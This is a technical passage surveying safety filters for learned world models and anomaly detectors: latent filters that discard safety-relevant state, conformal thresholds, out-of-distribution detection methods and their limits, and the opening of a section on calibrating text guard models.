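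A latent filter is a function r(z, u) of the latent z and the proposed action u, so it returns the same decision about u in any two scenes that have the same z. If u is safe in one scene and dangerous in the other, that decision must be wrong in one of them. Neither a better classifier nor a monitor that checks the world model's predictions can change this, because both receive only z and u. The effect resembles state merging in a learned shield, except that the encoder merges the scenes before the filter receives them.

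Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, describe a cart that balances a pole and must stay within two metres of the centre of its track. Their encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular velocity but drops the cart's position and speed. In one run, the cart starts at rest in the centre. In another, it starts 1.5 metres to one side, moving outwards. The two runs have identical latents throughout, and the world model predicts them without error. Yet the carts leave opposite ends of the track, one after 9.0 seconds and the other after 1.8.

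Accurate prediction doesn't show that a latent contains what a filter needs. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar point about the usual way of training the encoders that produce latents, which rewards latents that are easy to predict and sufficiently varied. If one part of a system evolves independently of another, an encoder can keep only the independent part and score perfectly, even if the part it dropped is unstable and needs constant correction.

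One proposed remedy is to train a second network to reconstruct the robot's actions from the latents at the start and end of a sequence. For linear systems, exact reconstruction provably prevents the encoder from dropping information about anything the actions can change within that sequence. This protection doesn't cover a fixed obstacle, because the robot's actions can't change it.

### Overlap and the minimum number of false blocks

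In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) use a log of actions labelled safe or dangerous to estimate what share of safe actions a filter must refuse because of its latent. Latents are continuous, so two logged actions almost never have exactly the same one. The researchers therefore group similar latents and similar actions into cells. Their estimate, the overlap, is the share of safe logged actions whose cell also contains a dangerous one.

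Suppose a log contains 100 safe and 10 dangerous actions in three cells.

| Cell | Safe actions | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 9 |

Cells B and C contain 60 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 60%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and permits no action logged as dangerous must block everything in both cells, including that 60% of the safe actions.

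The general proof uses the same count. Let cell j contain aⱼ safe and bⱼ dangerous actions. A filter that permits no logged danger must refuse every cell where bⱼ ≥ 1, so the number of safe actions it refuses is at least the sum of aⱼ over those cells. Dividing this sum by the total number of safe actions gives the overlap. A filter that refuses only those cells refuses exactly this share of safe actions, so the overlap is the highest possible lower bound.

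The overlap depends on the size of the cells. One dangerous action makes it 100% if a single cell covers everything, and it is zero if every action has its own cell, whatever the encoder has dropped. A single value therefore means little, but the measure is useful for comparing encoders with the same number of cells and the same log.

### Setting a conformal threshold

The filters that Mootz and colleagues tested don't use cells. Each has a small neural network that calculates a danger score from the latent and the action, and it refuses any action whose score reaches a threshold. They set the threshold by conformal calibration:

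1. They chose the share of dangerous actions that the filter may permit, 2%.
2. They set aside 598 dangerous actions that they hadn't used to train the encoder or the scoring network. Each came from a different episode.
3. They calculated the danger scores of these actions and sorted them from lowest to highest.
4. They multiplied 2% by 599, one more than the number of actions, and rounded down to 11. The 11th-lowest score became the threshold.

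The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under exchangeability, a new score is equally likely to take any rank among all the scores. With 598 old dangerous actions and one new one, there are 599 possible ranks. The filter permits the new action only if its score is below the threshold, which requires one of the 11 lowest ranks. The probability that the filter permits the new dangerous action is therefore at most 11/599, or 1.8%.

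This argument works for any score, even a random one. The guarantee limits how often the filter permits dangerous actions, but not how often it blocks safe ones. With random scores, the filter would still permit only about 2% of dangerous actions, but it would also block about 98% of safe ones.

The limit is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 598 independent calibration cases, the true rate of false permits has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, so a particular filter could easily have a rate of 2.4%. The limit applies to each dangerous proposal separately, so the risk adds up over a run.

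The rate also averages over different kinds of danger. Suppose one danger in ten comes from an obstacle and the rest come from walls. A filter that permits 15% of the obstacle dangers and 0.3% of the wall dangers still satisfies the guarantee, because its overall rate is about 1.8%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, show that setting a separate threshold for each group solves this problem when there are a few known groups. They also prove that no method can give a useful guarantee for every exact input if the inputs are continuous and nothing more is known about the data. Hullman and colleagues note that people still sometimes misread the average as a guarantee about the individual case.

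### A ball, a maze and a block

Mootz and colleagues tested latent filters in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal. In each episode, a block stands in one of seven places. The encoders receive two consecutive camera images and the ball's position and velocity. Only the images contain information about the block.

Each action is five pushes. If the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes instead. An action counts as dangerous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The researchers recorded 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions, of which about 17% were dangerous. They split the episodes into training, development, calibration and test sets.

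They compared three encoders that use the safety labels differently:

- The planner encoder belongs to the world model, which the researchers trained without safety labels. Its latent has 192 numbers.
- The jointly trained encoder has the same design, but its training also rewarded latents from which a network could predict the safety labels.
- The safety encoder is separate from the world model, and the researchers trained it only to predict danger and braking time. Its latent has 20 numbers, including the ball's position and velocity.

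The planner always used the original world model, and only the latent that the filter received was different. To measure the overlap, the researchers divided each latent into 100 groups and the actions into nine.

| | Planner encoder | Jointly trained encoder | Safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Dangerous actions permitted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Dangers caused by the block permitted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
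| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

All three filters permitted about 2% of dangerous actions, the rate they were calibrated for. But the filter with the planner encoder permitted more than 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block, compared with 2.9% for the filter with the safety encoder. Its overall rate stayed near 2% because it permitted very few of the other dangerous actions, which it could recognize from the ball's position and speed. An engineer who checked only the overall rate would have judged the three filters equally safe.

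The safety encoder also had the lowest overlap with 50 and 200 groups. With 200 groups, its overlap was 37%, compared with 84–86% for the planner encoder and 78–81% for the jointly trained one. Its filter also refused about half as many safe actions, although its latent has about a tenth as many numbers. This advantage in refusals depended on the threshold. At a permitted miss rate of 0.2%, the filters refused 67%, 64% and 28% of safe actions, in the order of the table, but at 20% they all refused about 4%.

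The overlap doesn't directly predict how many safe actions a trained filter refuses. With the planner encoder, the overlap was about 97%, but the filter refused only 30% of safe actions, because the scoring network can separate cases within a cell and the calibration allows some misses. A high refusal rate alone doesn't prove that an encoder has dropped information, because refusals also depend on how easily the network can use the information it receives. When Mootz and colleagues gave the same kind of network the exact positions of the ball and block and the ball's velocity, it refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% with the safety encoder.

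### Paired scenes

The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes to check directly whether each latent encoded the block. Both scenes in a pair have the same ball position, velocity, goal and proposed action. Only the block's position differs, which makes the action dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter handles a pair correctly only if it refuses the action in the dangerous scene and permits it in the safe one.

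The filter with the planner encoder got none of the 600 pairs right. It blocked the action in both scenes of 484 pairs (one false block per pair) and permitted it in both scenes of the other 116 (one false permit per pair). The filter with the jointly trained encoder got 10% of the pairs right, and the one with the safety encoder got 86% right.

The latents show why. With the planner encoder, the typical distance between the latents of a pair was about 0.001% of the distance between unrelated dangerous scenes. It was about 1% with the jointly trained encoder and 88% with the safety encoder. All three encoders received images that showed the block, so the planner encoder must have discarded it during compression.

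The paired test holds everything constant except the block's position. In an ordinary log, a filter can catch many dangers near an obstacle just by rejecting fast pushes in that part of the maze. That doesn't work on a pair, because the same push is safe in the other scene. But someone has to suspect that the block matters before building the pairs, and they need a simulator or physical set-up where they can move it.

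### The filters in use

Mootz and colleagues then ran the planner with each filter in 150 episodes. The goal was reachable in 109 of them because it was on the same side of the block as the ball. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of these goals, but 37% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block.

With the safety encoder, the planner still reached 72% of the reachable goals, while wall contacts fell to 6% and block contacts to 1%. With the planner encoder, it reached only 39%, and in the other 61% the filter kept stopping it until time ran out. Results were similar with the jointly trained encoder, where the planner reached 32%.

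The safety encoder wasn't better on every measure. Only 1% of episodes with the planner encoder ended in a wall contact, and none with the jointly trained one, but the ball rarely got anywhere with those encoders, so it had fewer chances to hit a wall. The same effect probably hid the planner encoder's problem with the block. Only 3% of its episodes ended in a block contact, and those four or five episodes are too few to compare reliably with the safety encoder's 1%.

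The comparison was also slightly uneven, because in the runs with the planner, the filter with the safety encoder used a scoring network that the researchers had trained together with the encoder. This version refused 19% of the safe logged actions and handled 79% of the scene pairs correctly.

All these results come from one environment and one world model, and the researchers trained the planner encoder and the jointly trained encoder only once each. They also calibrated the filters on random actions. A planner doesn't choose its actions at random, so the dangerous ones it proposes may not be exchangeable with those in the calibration set. The 2% limit therefore doesn't formally apply to the planner, and the paper leaves extending it to future work.

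Adding safety labels to a world model may still help. *Latent Safety Filters* trained 30 pairs of small encoders for the cart and pole. The encoders in each pair differed only in whether their training included a term that rewarded latents for revealing the cart's position. The paper then estimated how much the cart's distance from the centre could vary between situations with nearly the same latent. The median was about 1.6 metres without the term and about 6 centimetres with it. However, the term had a weight of 10, compared with 1 for the safety labels in the maze, and the encoders received the true state instead of images.

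### Dangers the camera doesn't record

A separate safety encoder can recover information that the planner encoder drops, but not information missing from the observation. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) distinguishes two problems that this missing information can cause. In an estimation gap, the robot can't tell whether the situation is already unsafe. In a prediction gap, it can recognize a failure once it happens but can't reliably anticipate it.

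In an experiment on estimation gaps, a robot held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. An ordinary camera shows melting but not temperature. In 20 trials, a filter with only this camera failed to lift the pan 85% of the time, while one that also had an infrared camera always lifted it.

In a simulated version, a vehicle heated up on a hot plate but looked burnt in the camera image only after it left. The world model therefore contained visible failures only off the plate. The filter's camera-only backup policy learned to stay on the plate, which avoided the images labelled as failures but let the vehicle overheat.

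Accuracy alone understated how much safety information the camera images lacked. A simple classifier using camera images of the wax labelled 87% of cases correctly, compared with 97% for infrared. But most cases were safe, so a classifier could score well while missing many dangerous ones. Kim and colleagues therefore also estimated how much of the uncertainty about safety each kind of image removed. Camera images removed 22% of it, and infrared images removed 80%.

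The researchers trained another world model that received only camera images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. This training taught the backup policy to lift the pan without infrared input, and the filter did so in all 20 trials. But it intervened at widely varying temperatures, often earlier than necessary, because the camera still couldn't show how hot the wax was.

In one experiment, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. The camera could show a spill but not whether the bottle held rice. The camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

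Kim and colleagues then set conformal thresholds using 50 recorded spills and a target miss rate of 12%. The camera-only filter had to refuse any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter with touch could permit movements with a predicted probability of up to 24%. In 50 new trials with a filled bottle, each filter permitted a spill in 14%, close to the target. In 50 trials with an empty bottle, the filter with touch permitted pouring in 60% and the camera-only filter in 18%. Calibration compensated for the camera-only filter's underestimates of spill risk with full bottles, but it also made the filter refuse most harmless movements with empty ones.

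## Anomaly detectors that block the unfamiliar

The camera-based filters for spills and toppled blocks learned from recorded failures. A developer who has no examples of a danger can instead use an anomaly detector, which scores how much each input differs from the training data and blocks inputs whose score exceeds a threshold. Researchers call the task of identifying such inputs out-of-distribution detection.

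A developer can set the threshold on held-out familiar data, for example so that 95% of it passes. This keeps false blocks on familiar inputs near 5%, but it does not limit false permits, because the developer has no dangerous examples to test on.

The rule also needs a measure of resemblance, and the choice of measure is an inductive bias. Suppose a delivery robot has learned only from images of dry pavement in sunshine. On an overcast day, nearly every pixel is darker, although the pavement is just as safe. A patch of clear ice changes only a few pixels. A detector that compares images pixel by pixel may stop the robot on the overcast day but let it drive onto the ice, while one that compares how the ground reflects light may do the opposite.

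Requiring new inputs to lie between the training examples doesn't work either. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that even ordinary test images almost always fall outside the region that the training images span, so a detector that applied the rule literally would block nearly every image.

### Classifier confidence

An early approach used the confidence of a classifier trained for some other task. The classifier calculates a score fₖ for each class k and converts the scores into confidences:

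confidence in class k = exp(fₖ) / Σᵣ exp(fᵣ).

If even the highest confidence is low, the detector treats the input as unfamiliar.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a very common type of neural network can be highly confident about inputs far from anything it was trained on. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the input. Multiplying an input by ever larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to the multiplier, and the confidence approaches 100%.

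For example, if the scores for two classes are 2x and x, the confidence in the first class is 1/(1 + exp(−x)). This is 73% at x = 1, 99.3% at x = 5 and 99.995% at x = 10. A classifier trained only on values of x between 0 and 1 is therefore most confident outside that range.

The theorem holds in almost every direction, as long as no region has two classes whose scores change in exactly the same way. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only moves the effect further out. The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded, so no image can be arbitrarily far away. But Hein and colleagues note that the same technique can still produce confident predictions on meaningless images.

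Radial basis function networks behave in the opposite way. Their scores are sums of bumps centred on the training examples, much like the kernels in safe Bayesian optimization. Far from the data, all the bumps fade towards zero, so the confidence approaches an even split between the classes. The paper gives a formula for how far an input must be from the data for the split to be nearly even. With two classes, bumps of the form exp(−d²) at distance d, and weights that differ by at most 10 in total, the confidence is between 49% and 51% for every input more than 2.5 units from the nearest training example. Two classifiers that agree on all the training data can therefore make opposite decisions about a remote input only because their architectures differ.

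Hein and colleagues proposed also training ReLU networks on noise images and penalizing confident predictions on them. Their stronger version searches around each noise image for the point where the network is most confident and lowers its confidence there. This reduced confidence on both noise and unrelated sets of real images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score is provably the highest far from the data. Both methods supply a default decision for remote inputs, but a proof about very distant inputs is little help with an unusual input closer to the data.

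### Likelihood

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data, and many can calculate a likelihood (a probability density) for any input. Researchers proposed blocking low-likelihood inputs in the 1990s and still recommended it in 2017. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that this method could fail badly. They trained a model called Glow on one set of images and tested it on a very different set. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

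| Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.46 | House numbers (SVHN): 2.39 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.96 | Handwritten digits (MNIST): 1.83 |

Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a difference of 1.075 bits per number adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model gave a typical image of a house number a density about 2^3,300 times that of a typical image of an animal or vehicle. A filter that blocked only low-likelihood images would have let the house numbers through.

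Two other types of generative model made the same mistake, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models hardly changed the result. Images of a single colour received even higher likelihoods, at 0.59 bits. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to animals and vehicles than to house numbers.

The main explanation for the foreign images' higher likelihood is that they vary less. Suppose a model has learned that each of d numbers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-likelihood of an input x is then a constant minus ½ × Σxᵢ². Data with mean 0 and variance s² score an average of ds²/2 below the constant. The gap is 0.5d for the training data and 0.4d for foreign data with a variance of 0.8, so the foreign data have a higher average log-likelihood.

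House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but a smaller variance. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximation that predicts higher likelihoods for house numbers almost regardless of what the model learns from CIFAR-10. They also made the images greyer, which reduces their variance, and the likelihoods rose. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes a general tendency to favour unfamiliar data that are simpler than the training set.

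A high density at one point doesn't mean inputs like it are common. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, but a typical sequence has about 600. Anyone who saw 1,000 heads would suspect a different coin. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests whether an input's likelihood is close to the values that familiar data usually receive, so an input with an unusually high likelihood also counts as unfamiliar. This test caught several of the foreign data sets that the earlier method had missed, but it can't catch foreign data whose likelihoods fall in the usual range.

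### Ensemble disagreement

Many recent methods in robotics use an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The networks should produce similar outputs where the data determine the answer and different outputs elsewhere, so the detector uses their disagreement as its score.

But networks that share their data and design can also share their mistakes. Suppose five networks trained on dry roads predict that a car will move between 0.99 and 1.01 metres in one time step, but the car is on ice and slides 1.5 metres. The predictions differ by at most 2 centimetres, yet all of them are wrong by about half a metre. Disagreement measures the spread of the predictions around their average, so it can be small even when that average is far from the truth.

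World models, which predict the latents a robot will encounter, can also drift from unfamiliar situations back towards ones that were common in the training data, even when the real robot would not go there. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested a widely used type of world model on four simulated control tasks. The model predicted 50 steps without new images, and the researchers measured how much five networks disagreed. When the predictions began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to its normal level as the predictions drifted, while the error in the predicted position of the robot's body kept growing.

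Models that predict body positions directly usually become unstable in unfamiliar states, which makes the problem visible. In the latent models, the drift hid the problem and also led to overestimated rewards. Some of the evidence for the drift comes from two-dimensional plots, which Berger and colleagues caution against treating as definitive. They suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone won't solve the problem, because it comes from how these models learn to represent the world.

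### An imagined escape

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* shows how this can cause a false permit. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy trained a world model on images of a simulated car that had to avoid two areas, one of which was never entered in the data. When the model simulated the car driving into that area, it predicted that the car would suddenly appear somewhere safe. A filter that relied on this prediction would permit the move.

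Checking whether the predicted latent looks familiar doesn't help, because the imagined safe position is perfectly familiar. Seo and colleagues instead check the transition, meaning the current latent together with the proposed action. An ensemble of five or ten small networks predicts the next latent, and each network gives a normal distribution instead of a single value. The disagreement score is

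entropy of the combined prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions.

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, and the subtraction removes ordinary randomness. If two networks both give heads and tails equal probability, the combined prediction and each separate one have an entropy of one bit, so the score is zero. If one network is certain of heads and the other of tails, the combined prediction still has an entropy of one bit but the separate ones have none, so the score is one bit. More data could resolve the disagreement in the second case, but not the randomness in the first.

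They set a conformal threshold ε for this score from held-out familiar runs. If both of its settings are 5%, at least 95% of future familiar runs should stay within the threshold on at least 95% of their steps. Unlike the conformal thresholds in the maze, which were set on dangerous actions, this one limits false alarms and gives no guarantee about missed dangers.

The filter, called UNISafe, then treats excessive disagreement as a failure. If ℓ(z) is the safety score of latent z, u is the disagreement and κ is a positive scaling factor, the new safety score is

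min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}.

The score is negative if the latent shows a known failure or the disagreement exceeds the threshold. The filter calculates its safety values from this score, so it also blocks actions that would later make an unfamiliar situation unavoidable. For the same reason, its backup policy learns to stay in familiar situations.

In one test, the simulated car had to stay out of areas that never appeared in its 1,000 training runs. For each way of measuring unfamiliarity, the table shows the share of safe states the filter rejected and the share of unsafe states it accepted.

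| Measure | False blocks | False permits |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with randomness removed | 7% | 5% |
| Spread of the networks' average predictions | 12% | 3% |
| Largest predicted randomness | 22% | 12% |
| Likelihood of latent and action | 2% | 13% |
| Likelihood of latent alone | 1% | 44% |

The last row shows the effect of the imagined escape. The threshold also had a large effect. Raising it by 0.3 increased the first method's false permits from 5% to 57%, and lowering it by 0.3 increased its false blocks from 7% to 15%.

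In the next, harder task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The researchers trained the world model on 3,000 runs, including both successes and failures, and tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
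| Trained on successes only, everything else unfamiliar | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| UNISafe, randomness removed | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, spread of average predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Using known failures alone lowered the failure rate to 30%, and adding disagreement lowered it to 20%. The version in the last row had slightly fewer failures, but it left 28% of the runs unfinished, so much of its extra safety came from stopping the robot from finishing its task. Two methods that learn pessimistic safety values for actions outside the data, without measuring disagreement, had failure rates of 33% and 41%.

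Seo and colleagues also used UNISafe on a real robot arm that removed blocks from a Jenga tower. They replayed 50 movement sequences that had made the tower collapse. Fewer of them ended in a collapse with UNISafe than with the filter that guarded only against recorded failures.

The method assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it. According to the paper, a prediction can be wrong even when the transition is familiar.

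### Adjusting caution to observed errors

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tests safety filters on such wrong predictions. Its simulated car drives 1.5 times as fast as usual in a slippery zone that was missing from the training data. The ensemble's disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, and UNISafe let the car hit an obstacle. Another recent filter, ACoFi, checks its safety estimates against values calculated from the same world model. Those values were wrong in the same way, so the check did not detect the error for several steps and the car crashed.

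At each step, the world model in Cao and Bansal's filter predicts the next latent, and the encoder then calculates the actual latent from the new camera image. The distance between the two is the prediction error. For the next decision, the filter considers every latent within a radius q of the new prediction and uses the lowest safety value it can find. Large recent errors increase q, which makes the filter more cautious.

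Adaptive conformal inference, a method from 2021, sets the radius. The filter keeps a record of past errors and chooses a radius that a share α of them exceeds. After each step, it updates this share:

new α = old α + λ × (target − miss),

where miss is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. In the tests with robot arms, the target was 20% and λ was 0.05. A miss therefore lowers α by 4 percentage points, which widens the radius, and a hit raises it by 1. Four hits balance one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate near 20%.

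This works even if conditions change, because the argument makes no assumption about where the errors come from. The average miss rate over T steps differs from the target by at most

(max{target, 1 − target} + λ) / (Tλ),

or 17/T with these settings. After 1,000 steps, the difference is at most 1.7 percentage points, but after 100 steps it can still be 17.

Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, because a very large one would include latents that don't correspond to any real situation. They set the cap using errors from separate calibration runs, and it weakens the guarantee. For the simulated arm, the theorem guarantees that in at least 95% of runs like the calibration runs, the error exceeds the radius on at most 30% + 17/T of steps, where T is the number of steps in the run. For a run of 100 steps, this is 47%. The theorem covers prediction errors and doesn't directly limit accidents.

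The filter can't react until a prediction has gone wrong. Suppose α is at 20% when a car reaches ice, and every prediction from then on is a miss. After five steps, α is zero and the radius is at its cap. At 15 decisions per second, the rate of Cao and Bansal's real arm, five steps take a third of a second, in which a car at 36 km/h covers about 3.3 metres. The radius may grow sooner, because the record begins to fill with large errors. At the start of a run, when there is no record yet, the filter sets the radius to its cap.

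In the slippery zone, the reaction was early enough to steer the car away from the obstacle. Cao and Bansal then used a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and a similar success rate to the others. When they changed the model's time step or delayed its camera images, their filter had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had fewer failures. UNISafe kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar, and the robot often stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more runs unfinished, partly because the controller hadn't learned to resume the task after an intervention.

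The real arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In 480 replayed runs, the researchers counted the failed throws each filter prevented and the successful ones it left intact. When a sudden jerk threw the tomato out of the pan, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many failures. When camera images were delayed by ten steps, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. The ensemble's disagreement again stayed below its threshold, probably because the outdated images still looked normal.

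The method measures errors between latents, so it depends on the encoder. With the cart-and-pole encoder, which drops the cart's position, the prediction error would stay at zero and the filter would not become more cautious.

### Unfamiliar inputs are not always dangerous

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should block inputs on which the model it protects makes mistakes, and that unfamiliarity is only a proxy for those mistakes. They call the set of inputs that a model handles correctly its scope, which can include unfamiliar inputs and exclude familiar ones.

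The researchers illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 image classifier. It was right on 93.7% of the original test images, 80.4% when they doubled the brightness factor, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four times. Suppose an anomaly detector that always distinguishes original images from brightened ones receives 1,000 originals and the same 1,000 at double brightness. It blocks all the bright images, including about 804 that the classifier would get right (false blocks), and permits all the originals, including about 63 that the classifier gets wrong (false permits).

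The objection doesn't apply when an image shows something outside the classifier's classes, such as a dinosaur for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Any label the classifier gives will be wrong, so blocking the image is always correct.

The researchers then tested six monitors in 54 combinations of image sets and networks. Very good scores for detecting unfamiliar images could give a false impression of safety, and comparing monitors by those scores didn't show which was best at catching the classifier's mistakes. Monitors worked better when their training data excluded images that the classifier got wrong.

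The robot experiments support both parts of the objection. UNISafe stalled in unfamiliar situations that the robot could have handled, and it missed the slippery zone, which looked familiar. But unfamiliarity was a useful warning, since adding it to the known failures reduced the failure rate in the block task by a third. A robot also has a particular reason to avoid unfamiliar situations, because its backup policy relies on the same predictions.

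Judging a monitor by the mistakes it catches requires labelled examples of those mistakes. These are easy to get from a standard set of test images but impossible to get for a danger nobody has recorded, which is the kind anomaly detectors are meant for. Guérin and colleagues propose a way to evaluate monitors, but their monitors still have to infer from familiar data which inputs will cause errors.

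Later work on monitoring also distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from wrong predictions. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the inputs are familiar. For camera-based aircraft landing systems, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) treats detecting a model's errors and detecting unfamiliar data as separate tasks.

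*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead proposes a monitor that checks whether the features the network relies on for its prediction are present in its internal representation, and rejects the prediction if they are missing. The monitor is meant to catch images that look normal and produce a confident answer without the evidence to support it. The developers still have to decide which internal features count as sufficient evidence.

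### When anomaly detection can be learned

No measure of unfamiliarity can work for every kind of foreign data. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied learners that train only on familiar data and must then distinguish it from foreign data. They call the task learnable if a single method gets arbitrarily close to the best possible performance on every combination of familiar and foreign data under consideration as the training data grows.

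If familiar and foreign data can overlap, a detector trained only on familiar data can't always learn which inputs to block. Suppose a certain image is equally common among familiar and foreign images. The detector should permit it if 10% of the images it will receive are foreign, but block it if 90% are. The training data contain no foreign images, so they are the same in both cases and can't show which decision is right.

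Fang and colleagues prove that even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detectors based on standard fully connected networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256^3,072 possible 32-by-32 colour images, and no data set could cover a noticeable share of them. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to detectors that only rank inputs by unfamiliarity, so the difficulty doesn't come just from choosing a threshold. Fang and colleagues conclude in both papers that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

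The task becomes learnable under stronger assumptions, such as a minimum distance between all foreign data and all familiar data. If the space is also bounded, a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training examples succeeds with enough data. This may explain why detectors do well when foreign images differ clearly from familiar ones in both subject and style. When the two are similar, as with two sets of small photographs of different animals, they may overlap and the guarantee may not apply.

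Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argue in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that the earlier results make the problem look harder than it often is. They relax the definition of learnability so that the amount of data needed may depend on the particular familiar data, instead of requiring one number that works for all. Even under this definition, a lack of overlap between familiar and foreign data isn't enough to make the task learnable, which disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper. But the task is learnable if there is a minimum gap between the two, if the density of either changes smoothly, or if the familiar data have a density and fill a region without holes or dents.

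Their general method permits an input only if no foreign data could occur there under the assumptions. With a minimum gap of τ, it permits everything within τ of a training example and blocks the rest. For example, if the log contains safe runs at 10, 20 and 30 km/h and the gap is 5 km/h, it permits speeds from 5 to 35 km/h. False blocks become rarer as the log grows, and false permits never occur if the gap is real.

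Many physical dangers have no such gap between safe and unsafe conditions. If accidents start at 50 km/h and the log includes safe runs at 49, the method permits speeds up to 54.

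## Calibration and thresholds in text guard models

Unlike an anomaly detector, which learns only from familiar data, a guard model for text learns from both safe and unsafe examples, so it can estimate the probability that a new text is harmful. Developers use guard models to check users' prompts to a chatbot, the chatbot's responses, or both. Whether a guard blocks an unseen text depends on its score and the threshold. A threshold calculated from how serious each type of error is works only if the scores are realistic probabilities.

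### From a text to a decision

Most guard models are language models trained to answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before answering, the model calculates a number, called a logit, for every word it might produce. The software around the guard takes the logits of the two verdict words and converts their difference s into a probability of harm p:

s = z_unsafe − z_safe,
p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)).

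The second formula is the sigmoid function. A score s of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 3 gives 95%, and a score of −6 gives 0.25%.

The guard blocks the text if p, its estimated probability of harm, is above the threshold. The usual default is 50%, so the guard picks the word with the higher logit. This treats false permits and false blocks as equally bad. If a false permit is 99 times as bad as a false block, the threshold should be 1%, and the guard must reliably distinguish a 0.5% chance of harm from a 2% chance.

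In a well-calibrated guard, about 2% of the texts with a probability of 2% really are harmful. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the guard's decisions into bins by confidence, which is p if the guard chose "unsafe" and 1 − p if it chose "safe". They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct decisions:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

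where n_m is the number of decisions in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a guard makes 80 decisions with an average confidence of 97%, of which 85% are correct, and 20 with an average confidence of 65%, of which 60% are correct. The ECE is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 5, or 10.6%.

A guard can have a low ECE and still not be useful. If 10% of texts are harmful, a guard that gives every text a 10% probability of harm has an ECE of zero but can't separate harmful texts from harmless ones. ECE is also of little use for checking calibration at strict thresholds. With the common choice of 15 equal-width bins, every text given a probability of harm below 6.7% falls into the same bin, so the ECE doesn't measure whether the guard is accurate around 1%.

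### Nine guard models in 2024

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. Three versions of Meta's Llama Guard, two of Nvidia's Aegis Guard, and WildGuard classified both prompts and responses. The other three classified only responses.

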